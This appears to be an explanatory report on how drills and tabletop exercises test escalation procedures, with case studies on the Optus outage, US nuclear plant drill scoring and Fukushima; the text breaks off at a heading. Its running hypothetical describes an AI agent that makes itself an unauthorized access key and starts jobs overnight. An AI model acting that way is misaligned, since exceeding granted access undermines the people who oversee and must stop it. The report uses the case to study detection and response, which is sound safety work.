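# Emergency drills and tabletop exercises as tests of escalation procedures for catastrophic risks

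## How drills and tabletop exercises test an escalation procedure

An escalation procedure sets out how an organisation moves from a warning sign to a decision and then to action. Nuclear plants, armed forces, hospitals and telephone companies keep such procedures, and companies that build advanced AI models have begun to write them. Organisations rehearse these procedures because the events they cover are rare. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through their response to an invented scenario without operating any equipment. In a drill, they carry out one function for real, such as reaching the on-call team or shutting down one system. Larger exercises run several parts of the response together in real time.

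In some fields, the law requires such rehearsals. The US Congress first required annual federal exercises in 1996, in an act on weapons of mass destruction. Since 2006, after the poor response to Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had to run a national exercise at least every two years, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. The current exercise began in April 2026 and runs into 2027.

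### One warning, six links

In a hypothetical case, an AI company lets several hundred AI agents run experiments on its computers overnight. At 3 a.m. a monitoring program raises an alert that one agent has made itself an unauthorized access key and is using it to start new jobs. Whether anyone stops the agent before morning depends on six steps: detect, classify, notify, decide, act and stand down.

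Detection worked in this scenario, but it could have failed. The monitor reads a feed of logs, and that feed could have stopped a month ago when an engineer moved the agents to new machines. A monitor that receives no logs looks the same as one that has nothing to report. People can also make detection fail, usually by muting an alert after two weeks of false alarms.

The on-call engineer now has to classify the alert. The company has four severity levels, and the top one has a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to take the next step. If an agent has access nobody gave it, the alert is top severity and the engineer must wake the incident lead. The rule matters because the engineer is tired, has seen many odd log lines turn out to be bugs, and does not want to wake a senior colleague over another one. It fails if the dashboard does not show who issued the key, or if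 the wording lets the engineer classify the incident as a software error.

To notify the incident lead, the engineer needs a working paging service and a current number. The lead may have left the company, or may be asleep with the phone on silent. Even if the message arrives, wording such as "possible anomaly, looking into it" can fail to convey that the lead needs to respond immediately.

If the lead does get up, somebody must decide whether to stop this one agent or all of them, and stopping all of them ruins a week of expensive experiments. The decision is delayed if only one executive may give that order and the executive is on a plane, if there is a deputy who does not know they are the deputy, or if the lead wants one more hour of data. Ordinary technical faults, such as a failed conference line or logs that the lead cannot open from home, delay it just as long.

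Acting means revoking the key and halting the jobs. The shutdown script may lack permission on the new machines, or it may stop the jobs on its list and miss the ones the agent started. An engineer in a hurry may also halt the wrong cluster.

The last step, standing down, gets the least attention. Someone has to establish that the danger is over, restart the experiments and tell everyone who received the warning. Restarting from last night's backup could bring the rogue key back. If nobody is responsible for declaring the emergency over, some of the team goes to bed while the rest keeps working from outdated information.

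A real escalation chain failed at several of these points in Australia in September 2025. Optus, the country's second-largest telephone company, upgraded a firewall after midnight on the 18th, which stopped many calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, from getting through. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage independently, found at least ten mistakes in the upgrade, including wrong instructions from Optus to its contractor Nokia (RNZ, 2025). Planners had rated the job low risk, and the summary of the review in TelSoc's *News and Events*, an Australian telecommunications bulletin, also mentions missed warning signs and flawed escalation.

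The emails from Optus (2025) show how the notification step worked during an outage. The company emailed a government alert address at 2:45 p.m., and another message in the same chain put the number of affected calls at 10. *Australia's telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* (Muzaffar, 2025) reported that the address had gone out of use a week earlier and that the warning went unread for more than a day. Schott's review counted more than 600 calls, of which about 75% failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* (2025). Optus, citing the police, put the number of linked deaths at two.

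### Kinds of exercise and the links they reach

The usual terms come from US guidance, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It divides exercises into discussion-based kinds (seminar, workshop, tabletop and game) and operations-based kinds (drill, functional exercise and full-scale exercise). HSEEP does not use the six links above, so the last two columns of the table are inferred from what participants do in each kind. Games are a special case, discussed later.

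| Kind | What participants do | Links it can test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to an overview of the plan | None; it teaches the chain | All six links |
| Workshop | Write or revise the plan | None; it may expose a link that the plan lacks | All six links |
| Tabletop | Discuss a scenario with a facilitator | Classify and decide, as judgements; notify and stand down, as knowledge of the plan | Whether the monitor, the phone and the shutdown work; speed |
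| Drill | Perform one function for real | Any single link, most easily notify or act | The hand-overs between links |
| Functional | Respond in real time, usually with simulated movement of people and equipment | Classify, notify, decide and stand down, with their hand-overs | Act; usually detect |
| Full-scale | Respond in real time, with real people and equipment moving | Classify to stand down | Detect, unless organisers feed a false signal to the monitor |

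Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* puts the length of a tabletop at four to eight hours. Tabletops are good at exposing disagreement. For example, two managers may discover that each believed the other could order a shutdown. FEMA advises facilitators to tell participants that they are deciding in a no-fault setting, which helps them admit that they do not know the plan. But a participant who answers "I would call the incident lead" has shown only that they believe they would make the call. Organisers can also use injects, the pieces of scenario information they hand out, to take a team through weeks of events in a few hours, so a tabletop provides very little evidence about whether the real team would have been fast enough.

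By contrast, HSEEP describes a drill as narrow, carried out in isolation and measured against an established standard. The company in the invented case could page its incident lead at 3 a.m. on a random night and time the reply. This would be a no-notice exercise, in which organisers do not tell participants when the test will come. The lack of notice matters most here for testing the notify link, because a page at 11 a.m. on an agreed Tuesday would test the paging software but hardly test whether the lead responds.

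Functional and full-scale exercises can show whether the engineer's message gives the lead enough information to make a decision, which six separate drills cannot. They cost far more, and they still tend to skip detection, because the organisers usually begin with a message saying that something has happened. To test detection, the organisers would have to plant a harmless imitation of the fault where the monitor should detect it. Some companies, including Google, go further and deliberately cause real failures in live systems.

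### Injects, evaluators and the report afterwards

An inject can be an email from a worried user, an alarm from detection software or a news story. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* that some injects carry no task, only information that will matter later. They ran 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. Hazard analysis is one source of material for AI exercises. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method to AI companies. It suggests that the companies share the resulting loss scenarios with government bodies, which could build tabletop exercises on them.

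In operations-based exercises, controllers run the scenario from a master scenario events list. Each line gives a time, a sender, a recipient, a message and the response the planners expect. For the invented company, the monitor's alert might reach the on-call engineer at 3:04, with a page to the incident lead expected by 3:15.

If the engineer has paged nobody by 3:15, controllers can send what HSEEP calls a contingency inject, perhaps a call from a colleague who has noticed the strange jobs. This keeps one early failure from wasting the other participants' time, but it also means that an exercise can finish even though a step in the escalation failed. Completing an exercise is therefore no evidence that the procedure works, and the results will show the failure only if somebody wrote down the missed page.

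Evaluators watch the exercise with a guide that lists critical tasks and preset time targets. FEMA's sample objective, for example, gives a city's staff 15 minutes from first notification to issue a public alert about a chemical spill. Afterwards, the evaluators compare what happened with what the plan required and look for the root cause of any difference. An engineer who pages nobody may have had a wrong number, an unclear severity table or a habit of waiting until morning, and each problem needs a different fix. Vykopal and colleagues used software that turns the expected steps into milestones, which are true-or-false conditions with a logged time. They found that exercise designers had the most difficulty with moving away from thinking in stories and considering what happens if participants never take the expected action.

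Straight after the exercise, participants give their first impressions in a meeting known as a hot wash. The evaluators then draft the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what needs correcting, and attach an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline. In June 2026 FEMA proposed to extend the use of its standard exercise forms for this paperwork. Some FEMA grants require the forms, and the agency expects 471 submissions from 253 state, local and tribal governments, at an average of about 31 hours' work each (Federal Register, 2026).

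Correcting the faults an exercise reveals is harder than reporting them. Under HSEEP, organisations should track every correction until it is complete and check that it worked. But in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA itself had no formal way of tracking corrections from national exercises, as Legis1 recounts. FEMA has since dealt with the problem, but the results of the national exercises remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot see which faults recurred.

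### Strategy games and model evaluations

HSEEP counts games among its exercises, and they superficially resemble tabletops. A game puts players, often in two or more teams, into a situation with rules and lets them see what follows from their choices. Because games are meant for exploration, they have no prescribed right move, and a move that surprises the organisers may be the most useful result. A test of a procedure instead checks whether people take the prescribed action, such as whether the engineer pages the lead by 3:15.

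The distinction between testing a plan and deciding what it should be is not always clear in practice. FEMA lists the validation of plans among the possible outcomes of a game, and a tabletop can easily turn into a debate about what the plan ought to be. One workable way to tell the two apart is to check whether anyone recorded, before the exercise, what would count as a failure.

An evaluation of an AI model differs from a drill because it tests the model, not the escalation procedure. Evaluators might measure whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes policies in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a capability threshold. Under such a policy, the evaluation result triggers the measures, but the evaluation cannot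 show whether anyone reads that result on a Friday night, or whether the person who reads it has the authority to halt a release. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than to fire escapes, which in this analogy are what an emergency drill tests.

A review of documents is even weaker evidence about an organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether their published frameworks define escalation procedures. It gives the chipmaker NVIDIA 75% on that point and quotes the company's statement about regular safety drills. The score measures only the text, and a clearly written procedure can still fail if, for example, it lists a phone number that no longer works.

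### Three calculations

How much confidence should a good record of exercises buy? Some short arithmetic gives a feel for it, provided the assumptions stay in view.

**Six good links make a mediocre chain.** Suppose that each link works 95% of the time, that the links fail independently of one another, and that the response succeeds only if all six work. The chance of success is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74,$$

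so about one warning in four fails to get through. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

The assumption that links fail independently is shaky, because real links share causes of failure, such as one network outage that silences both the monitor and the pager. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, by RAND's Brian Jackson, Kay Sullivan Faith and Henry Willis (2010), also treats failures as independent, and calls this an approximation that keeps the analysis manageable. Shared causes can make the whole chain more reliable. If each link works 95% of the time, the chain works 95% of the time when all the failures happen on the same nights, but only 70% of the time when no two links ever fail on the same night. However, shared causes make backups less useful. A second paging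 system that also works 95% of the time raises the notify link to 99.75% if the two systems fail independently, and adds nothing if both run over the same network.

The calculation also treats each link as either working or broken. RAND separates failures that end a response from failures that only weaken it, and a lead who answers after 40 minutes belongs in the second group.

**Ten passes prove little.** Suppose the company has exercised its chain ten times without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, and each exercise is an independent trial with that same rate, the chance of ten straight passes is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

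$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

An escalation chain that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten exercises in a row about one time in twenty. Ten straight passes therefore put an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate, at the usual 95% confidence. The approximation $3/n$ for $n$ passes gives 30% here and gets more accurate as $n$ grows. To bring the limit below 5%, the company would need 59 passes in a row, which would take nearly 15 years at one exercise a quarter.

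Even this is generous, because it assumes that the real emergency resembles the exercises. Ten announced rehearsals during office hours are much weaker evidence about a 3 a.m. emergency than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the chain stayed the same throughout, but staff leave and software changes, so the early passes may come from a procedure that no longer exists.

**Hidden faults wait for the next test.** Some faults give no sign until somebody uses the link, like the dead address in the Optus case. Suppose that such a fault arises on average once in two years, at a constant rate $\lambda = 0.5$ per year, that only a test reveals it, that every test finds it, and that repair is immediate. With a test every $T$ years, the share of time during which the link is broken is

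$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

Yearly tests give about 21%, quarterly tests about 6%, and monthly tests about 2%. These figures are close to $\lambda T/2$ because a fault arrives, on average, around the middle of the interval and lasts until the next test. The effect on a chain is larger. If all six links develop independent faults of this kind and the company tests them all on the same day, the whole chain is intact about 32% of the time with yearly tests and 70% with quarterly ones.

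This is a strong argument for frequent small drills over rare large exercises, at least for testing phone numbers, permissions and scripts. But it assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, which is doubtful. Contact details tend to stop working when somebody changes them. The address that Optus used had been out of service for only a week, so a quarterly test would probably have missed it. Sending a test message right after every change would catch that sort of fault.

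### Rare events and thin evidence

A fire brigade learns from ordinary fires whether its procedures work. RAND points out that everyday emergencies show how well a response system works, but large disasters are too rare to do so. A company or government that waits for a catastrophe to test its escalation procedure learns of any flaws too late to fix them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, but very little on responding to it. He separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. Response plans, and therefore drills, apply to the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing in prevention.

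Exercises are needed because catastrophes are rare, but that rarity also makes it hard to check whether good exercise results predict good responses. A researcher would have to compare the two across many real events, and for most catastrophes those events do not exist. Pandemic planners are among the few who have run large exercises and then faced a real pandemic. Smaller incidents are an imperfect substitute, because a system may cope well up to some level of demand and then fail. RAND calls such a system brittle, and an exercise of modest size will not reveal the level at which it fails.

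Better records would help. RAND researchers reviewed 70 after-action reports on 65 operations, nearly all of them real incidents, to find what had failed and how badly. They could count the failures, but the reports contained too little information about the severity of the consequences to calculate a reliability figure for a realistic response. A failed exercise is still good evidence, because a pager that did not ring at 3 a.m. needs fixing whatever the scenario was. A pass is much harder to interpret, since even a long run of passes may mean only that the scenarios were easy.

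## Nuclear power plants in the United States: drills that are scored

Operators of American nuclear plants measure how often their staff take the right step in drills and report the percentage to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. If the percentage falls too low, the NRC inspects more. Few other fields have tried to score exercises and act on the scores. The plants' experience shows how such a score is useful and how a plant could raise it without becoming safer.

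### From Three Mile Island to compulsory exercises

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and the reactor started losing cooling water. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and the plant did not declare an emergency until almost 7 a.m. Two days later, NRC officials mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for one taken outside it, and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh eventually advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Local evacuation plans covered a five-mile radius, and county officials spent the weekend writing plans for a twenty-mile radius.

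In June 1979 the NRC began to reconsider emergency planning. Its 1980 rule required plants to submit detailed procedures for carrying out their plans, and it extended planning to zones around each site, the main one reaching about ten miles. It also tied a plant's licence to FEMA's judgement of the state and local plans. Exercises became a condition of running a reactor. The regulation quoted in the Federal Register (2005) requires them to test the timing and content of procedures, the emergency equipment, the communications networks and the public warning system.

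At first each plant exercised its plan every year. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned for a two-year interval, which the NRC (1996) adopted in a rule that took effect in July 1996. The two-year cycle still applies, with smaller drills in between.

### Who judges whom

The company that runs the plant classifies the emergency and notifies the authorities, and state and local officials decide what the public should do, as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, explains in *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*. In an exercise, the NRC evaluates the company's staff and FEMA evaluates the governments. When the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania held its exercise in April 2026, FEMA assessed Pennsylvania and Maryland and had 90 days to send its evaluation to the NRC, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth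 of Pennsylvania* (2026). The NRC then decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken.

The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), which has been the guide for inspectors since July, allots them 80 to 85 hours for each exercise, held every two years. Inspectors concentrate on classification, notification, estimates of the radiation dose, and the plant's advice on protecting the public, such as sheltering or evacuation. The control-room crew works in a simulator and has to notice problems on its instruments, so the exercise tests the detect link, which most large exercises skip. It tests the act link less fully. Repair teams collect tools and protective equipment and go to the right place in the plant, but they only simulate the repair, because nobody may operate a working reactor's equipment for practice.

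Inspectors also may not discuss the mistakes they see with the company until the company has finished its own critique and senior managers have reviewed it. The NRC wants to know whether the company can find its own mistakes without help.

### Four classes and two clocks

Each of the four emergency classes has its own triggers, such as a certain radiation level or the loss of a cooling system, and the shift manager declares which class applies. Defined thresholds let staff start planned measures quickly (NEI, 2012).

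| Class | Condition of the plant | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be slipping, but no release that needs action outside the plant is expected | The plant notifies the authorities and keeps watch |
| Alert | A substantial loss of safety, actual or possible | Staff open the plant's emergency centres |
| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failures of systems that protect the public | Non-essential workers leave the site |
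| General emergency | Core damage, actual or imminent, with a possible failure of containment | The plant recommends shelter or evacuation for the public |

Rules adopted in 2011 require a plant to be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes after its instruments show that a threshold has been crossed, which is one of two time limits that apply. The rules expressly forbid using those minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. Without this prohibition, a crew that expected to restore a pump in ten minutes would have good reason to wait.

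After the declaration, NRC rules give the plant another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The authorities must receive at least the emergency class, so an unanswered call does not count. Inspectors treat a foreseeable delay, such as one caused by an out-of-date call list, as a failure to comply. An operator like Optus, which emailed a dead address, would fail this test. The plant has at most half an hour from instrument reading to notification, far less than the reporting deadlines in AI laws.

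### The drill score

The scores date from 2000, when the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process. The agency had tightened its standards after Three Mile Island, and plant owners complained that the detailed rules distracted them from significant safety issues. By the mid-1990s, Congress was demanding objective criteria and more freedom for owners in how to meet them (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026).

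For emergencies, the main measure is the drill and exercise performance indicator:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{classifications, notifications and recommendations that were timely and accurate}}{\text{opportunities to make them}}$$

Both counts cover the previous eight quarters. Under the guideline text quoted in NEI (2019), plants must include evaluated exercises and real emergencies. They also include smaller drills they designate in advance.

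The NRC gives each indicator a colour. Green brings only routine inspection, while white and yellow bring progressively more attention from the NRC. When the system began, a score below 90% was white and one below 70% was yellow. Red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin for other indicators, but emergency preparedness has no red band. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that there is no risk basis for linking a particular drill score to a mandatory shutdown. The agency relies on inspectors and formal orders to stop a decline before it would warrant a shutdown.

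A plant with 45 successes in 50 opportunities scores exactly 90%, which is still green. But with a sample this small, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, if each opportunity is an independent trial (by Wilson's method, which behaves well near 100%). A plant with a true rate of 85% would still score 90% or better about 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would fall below 90% about 4% of the time. The score can distinguish a very poor plant from a good one, but it does not reliably distinguish a true rate of 85% from one of 95%.

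The real uncertainty is larger, because fifty opportunities contain less information when they are not independent. One exercise may produce several opportunities for the same crew in the same scenario, and a crew that misreads the first instrument may also get the next two steps wrong.

Pooling the results can also hide repeated failure at one task. For example, the 50 opportunities might be 22 classifications, 22 notifications and 6 recommendations about whether the public should leave home. A plant that got every classification and notification right but five of the six recommendations wrong would still score 90%. The NRC expects inspectors to look at the separate components when an old weakness recurs, but the overall score would stay green.

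There is some evidence that the score reflects the quality of a plant's emergency preparedness. The NRC checked it against data from 70 plants for 1994 to 1997, and the plants it identified were generally those whose preparedness was already known to be deteriorating. However, no plant's colour depended on the score at the time, so the check did not test how well the score works once managers have a reason to raise it.

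### Staff and equipment

A plant could get a high drill score by sending the same excellent team to every drill. The second indicator guards against this by measuring the percentage of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event during the previous eight quarters. The original thresholds were 80% for white and 60% for yellow. The requirement is modest, since each person needs only one drill in two years and gets credit however poorly they perform.

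The third indicator used to measure the percentage of warning sirens that worked in regular tests. Many plants have since replaced their sirens with the federal system that sends warnings to mobile phones and broadcasters, which left them with no siren data to report. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Frequently Asked Question 22-01* (2022) sets out the replacement indicator, and the NRC's *Change Notice 26-029* (2026) updated the inspection manual to match in July 2026.

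The new indicator covers two emergency centres, one for technical support and one for overall command, and the equipment needed to carry out the plan. It counts the times in a quarter when a fault prevented a vital emergency function for more than 168 continuous hours (one week) and the plant had no substitute in place. One such event turns the indicator white, and three turn it yellow. These thresholds are based on professional judgement.

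This indicator measures how quickly a plant repairs faults, but it reveals less about hidden faults than the siren tests did. The 168 hours start when somebody discovers the fault, so a telephone link that failed six months ago does not count until someone tries to use it, and then the plant has another week. The indicator also doesn't measure whether a warning would reach people's phones. Checking that now depends on FEMA's evaluations.

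### Correcting a fault and testing the repair

A wrong classification in an exercise lowers the plant's score, but the NRC reserves most of its enforcement for how the company responds to the mistake. Its guide to grading inspection findings, which the NRC (2026) revised in May, has separate charts for a poor critique and for a failure to correct a known weakness. A company that admits a mistake and fixes it is better off than one that overlooks it, which gives staff a reason to be frank. FEMA tries to encourage the same frankness in its tabletops by reassuring participants that the exercises are no-fault.

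Before each exercise, inspectors read the plant's record of weaknesses since the last one and choose some to watch for. If a weakness recurs, they review its whole history to see whether the correction worked. A single recurrence or success does not settle the question. A success, for example, may have come from "one well-drilled team".

The NRC can also ask for a remedial exercise if the staff perform too badly to show that they have kept their key skills. It can do so even if the emergency team made no mistakes, because the scenario leaked, never called for those skills, or was run in a way that gave the team no chance to show them.

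Retesting the Shoreham plant on Long Island took unusually long. In February 1986 its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, held an exercise in which New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part, so company employees filled the roles of local responders. FEMA found deficiencies, including a slow response to two simulated road accidents that blocked evacuation routes. The company revised its plan and training and held another exercise in June 1988, after which FEMA judged the plan adequate, though the plant never entered commercial service. The second exercise provided evidence that the company's employees had improved, but not about how the police and county officials would perform, because they stayed away again. Residents would have expected those officials to take charge in an emergency.

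### The Witt report

The most prominent criticism of the system came from James Lee Witt, who had run FEMA under President Clinton. Governor George Pataki of New York hired him in 2002 to review emergency planning around the Indian Point plant. Public Utilities Fortnightly reported that the plant stood 35 miles north of New York City and that 300,000 people lived within ten miles of it, more than around any other American plant.

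Witt's draft appeared in January 2003. It found that the plans were based on complying with regulations rather than on a strategy for protecting people, and that they did not "protect the people from an unacceptable dose of radiation", according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Plants Slammed for No Terror Planning*. The draft also said a terrorist attack might cause a larger or faster release than the plans allowed for.

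Six days later, the NRC (2003) replied that its rules already required comprehensive plans and periodic exercises to ensure that protective actions "can and will be taken". It later concluded that the draft gave "undue weight" to the impact of a terrorist attack. FEMA disagreed with some of the criticisms but thought several deserved consideration, both around Indian Point and nationally. Both agencies' responses appear in *Nuclear Regulation* (2003), testimony to Congress by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office).

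Witt's firm received 72 submissions on the draft and published its final report in March. In an appendix, the firm acknowledged that Indian Point complied fully with NRC and FEMA requirements and said it had not meant to imply that terrorism would cause faster and larger releases, according to WPCNR (2003), a local news site. FEMA approved the plans that July.

The concession about terrorism weakened the draft's most alarming claim. The concession about compliance weakened the draft much less, because Witt's complaint was that a plant could meet every requirement and still leave people unprotected. To answer it, the agencies needed evidence that meeting the requirements protects people, and exercises provide only part of that evidence. They can show that officials order an evacuation in time, but not whether 300,000 people would get out, because residents do not have to take part.

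The rules eventually moved in the direction of the fast-release criticism, possibly because of it. In February 2002 the NRC ordered every plant to review how its security and emergency plans fitted together, as the Federal Register records. Since the 2011 rule, each plant has had to practise certain scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including an armed attack and an accident that escalates quickly to one of the two highest classes.

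### Do scores encourage easy drills?

The plant writes the scenario for its own exercise, and the scored opportunities are identified beforehand. A manager could therefore raise the plant's score in several ways, some of them within the rules.

The simplest way to raise the score is to add easy opportunities. If the plant with 45 successes in 50 fails once more, it has 45 in 51, or 88.2%, and turns white. Ten successes in ten simple simulator sessions would then give it 55 in 61, or 90.2%, and return it to green. The extra practice may help, but the crew could be just as likely as before to fail in a hard case.

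The NRC guards against this in several ways in the exercises held every two years. A companion part of its *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), on reviewing scenarios, requires inspectors to check that the events are credible, logical and challenging, and that the scenario is reasonably different from those of the past two years. About 45 days before the exercise, inspectors meet the plant's planners and FEMA to review the scenario, which stays confidential until the exercise is over. If a controller prompts a player, the plant can lose the point.

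These checks prevent the most obvious abuses, but they are fairly limited. Reviewers are allotted 10 to 12 hours for a scenario review, and the plant itself verifies the technical details. Participants know the week of the exercise, and planners may place some of them near a remote emergency centre before it starts, so activation times can be shorter than they would be in a real emergency. A varied set of scenarios can still leave out the accident that eventually happens, as was the case at Fukushima in 2011.

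Changing the formula would not remove the incentive. NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program*, a draft the industry circulated in 2023, counts missed objectives over eight quarters instead of calculating a percentage. One miss is green and two are yellow. Easy drills could no longer offset a failure, but a plant would have a reason to hold fewer drills, because each one adds a chance to miss. A team that meets its objective 90% of the time has a 74% chance of staying green over ten attempts and only an 8% chance over forty.

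Having an outsider watch the drills keeps both kinds of score reliable, and the NRC has just cut back on this. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with earlier and related ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. Inspections of drills, changes to emergency thresholds and the upkeep of the emergency programme are now every two years instead of every year, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm with a nuclear practice. Inspectors will still watch three drills or similar activities in the year between exercises.

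The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections used many hours and found very little. That is a reasonable basis for moving inspectors elsewhere but a weaker one for watching fewer drills, because companies grade most of their own drills, and a good record is convincing only if somebody independent checks the grading. The agency has also changed its screening criteria so that inspectors will document fewer minor findings, which will make it harder to tell from the record whether cutting inspections did any harm.

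Drill results may soon matter more. In July 2026, under a presidential order, the NRC (2026) proposed letting plants with any type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with planning zones fitted to each design. Under that approach, a plant relies more on what its staff demonstrate in drills and less on detailed rules about the plan. The proposal would cover existing plants as well as new ones, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). It was still pending in late October.

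## Fukushima Daiichi: drills that left out the accident

Before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, years of drills had prepared the people in charge for a different and much easier accident. The government ran a national nuclear drill every year. In October 2008 national and local officials, staff of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and about 600 residents took part in a drill at the plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded it. Three reactors lost their cooling, and more than 146,000 people had to leave their homes.

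### What the planners assumed

A nuclear plant needs alternating current (AC), from the grid or diesel generators, to drive most of its large pumps. It also needs direct current (DC), from batteries, for its instruments and many of its controls. Engineers call the loss of all AC power a station blackout. NAIIC, the investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament, reported in 2012 that planning for a blackout had left out the loss of DC power. TEPCO had also assumed in its severe accident manual that staff could still read the reactor's instruments, and had made no provision for a prolonged blackout.

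Since 2006 both TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA nevertheless told power companies that they did not need to consider a blackout, because it was improbable, and then asked them to write the justification. The third volume of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) lists partial and complete loss of DC power among the triggers for notifying the government. TEPCO was therefore required to report the loss of its batteries, but it had no plan for working without them.

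The government's drills left out severe accidents and never combined a nuclear accident with a natural disaster, which Japan planned for separately. Even after an earthquake struck another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in 2007, NISA still treated a combined disaster as unlikely. NAIIC found that as the drills grew larger they lost their substance, until officials held them "for cosmetic purposes". Embarrassment may have been part of the reason. A second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had hesitated to strengthen its emergency guidelines because it had repeatedly assured residents that nuclear power was safe and feared that new precautions would worry them.

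### A condenser that nobody had trained on

The tsunami arrived at 3:36 p.m., and Unit 1 lost both kinds of power within about a quarter of an hour. It had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor without pumps by passing its steam through a tank of water, but the condenser's valves needed electricity. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely when the power failed, and that the condenser did no more cooling after that.

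The crew could not see this because their instruments were dead. They had stopped the condenser by hand about half an hour before the wave, to check for leaks according to several of them, so nobody could assume it was running. The crew came to think that it was not working, but their view never reached the plant's emergency headquarters, according to the independent ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that, under the plant's rules, the shift supervisors decided how to operate the reactors. But the headquarters directed the wider response, and its staff were mistaken about the state of the reactor that needed help most urgently.

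NAIIC found that TEPCO had no manual or training programme for operating the condenser. In a drill, an instructor could have blanked the simulator's instruments and asked the crew whether the condenser was on, which would have exposed the gap in their training within minutes. TEPCO's assumptions about a blackout ruled out that exercise.

A drill would probably not have revealed the fault in Unit 1's water gauge. At 10:10 p.m. the plant told officials that water still covered the unit's fuel, but the level had fallen below the top of the fuel. The gauge was not designed to work in accident conditions. Finding this fault would have taken an engineering test, because in an exercise a gauge shows whatever reading the scenario specifies.

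### The warning gets out, mostly

The plant notified NISA of the blackout by telephone at 3:42 p.m., six minutes after the wave. At 4:45 p.m. it reported a full nuclear emergency, because it could no longer inject water into Units 1 and 2. The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* (2012) dates that emergency from about 3:36 p.m., so recognising and reporting it took more than an hour, compared with half an hour for an American plant. Given that the site was flooded and the instruments had failed, this was one of the better parts of the response.

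Japanese plants also practised notification, and national guidance recommended a separate drill for it, but practising calls does not help when every line is down. The plant tried to reach the nearby town of Namie by fax, telephone, mobile phone, satellite phone and hotline, and could not confirm that anything had got through. TEPCO staff finally visited the town on 13 March. When planners left earthquakes out of the nuclear drills, they also excluded this kind of communications failure.

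### The off-site centre

Under the national plan, officials from Tokyo, the prefecture and the towns would run the response together from an off-site centre within five kilometres of the reactors. The drills used this building, but on 11 March the earthquake knocked out its power, phones and fax.

The vice-minister who was to take charge left Tokyo at about 4 p.m. but did not arrive until around midnight because the roads were damaged. The centre began partial operation at 3:20 the next morning. Only one of the six nearby towns sent anybody. On 15 March the staff had to abandon the building, which was not designed to keep out radiation, and move to a hall about 60 kilometres from the plant. The government had named Minamisoma's city hall as a backup site, but the city was using it to respond to the earthquake.

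According to the Investigation Committee, the government wrote its emergency manual on the assumption that the centre would work. Each drill held there would have made the arrangement look sounder, since the building had power and the roads were open during drills. Organisers could have tested that assumption by declaring the centre unusable halfway through a drill and watching where people went. That would have cost almost nothing and might have shown that the city would need the backup building for something else.

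The same problem affected the decision about whom to evacuate. Officials were supposed to rely on computer forecasts of where radiation would spread, which needed data from the plant. During the accident that data never came, so the forecasts were too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. The annual drills had included the forecasting system, and some of the people involved had known its limits, but there was no backup. The plan also had no triggers for evacuation based directly on conditions inside the reactor.

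### Confusion in Tokyo

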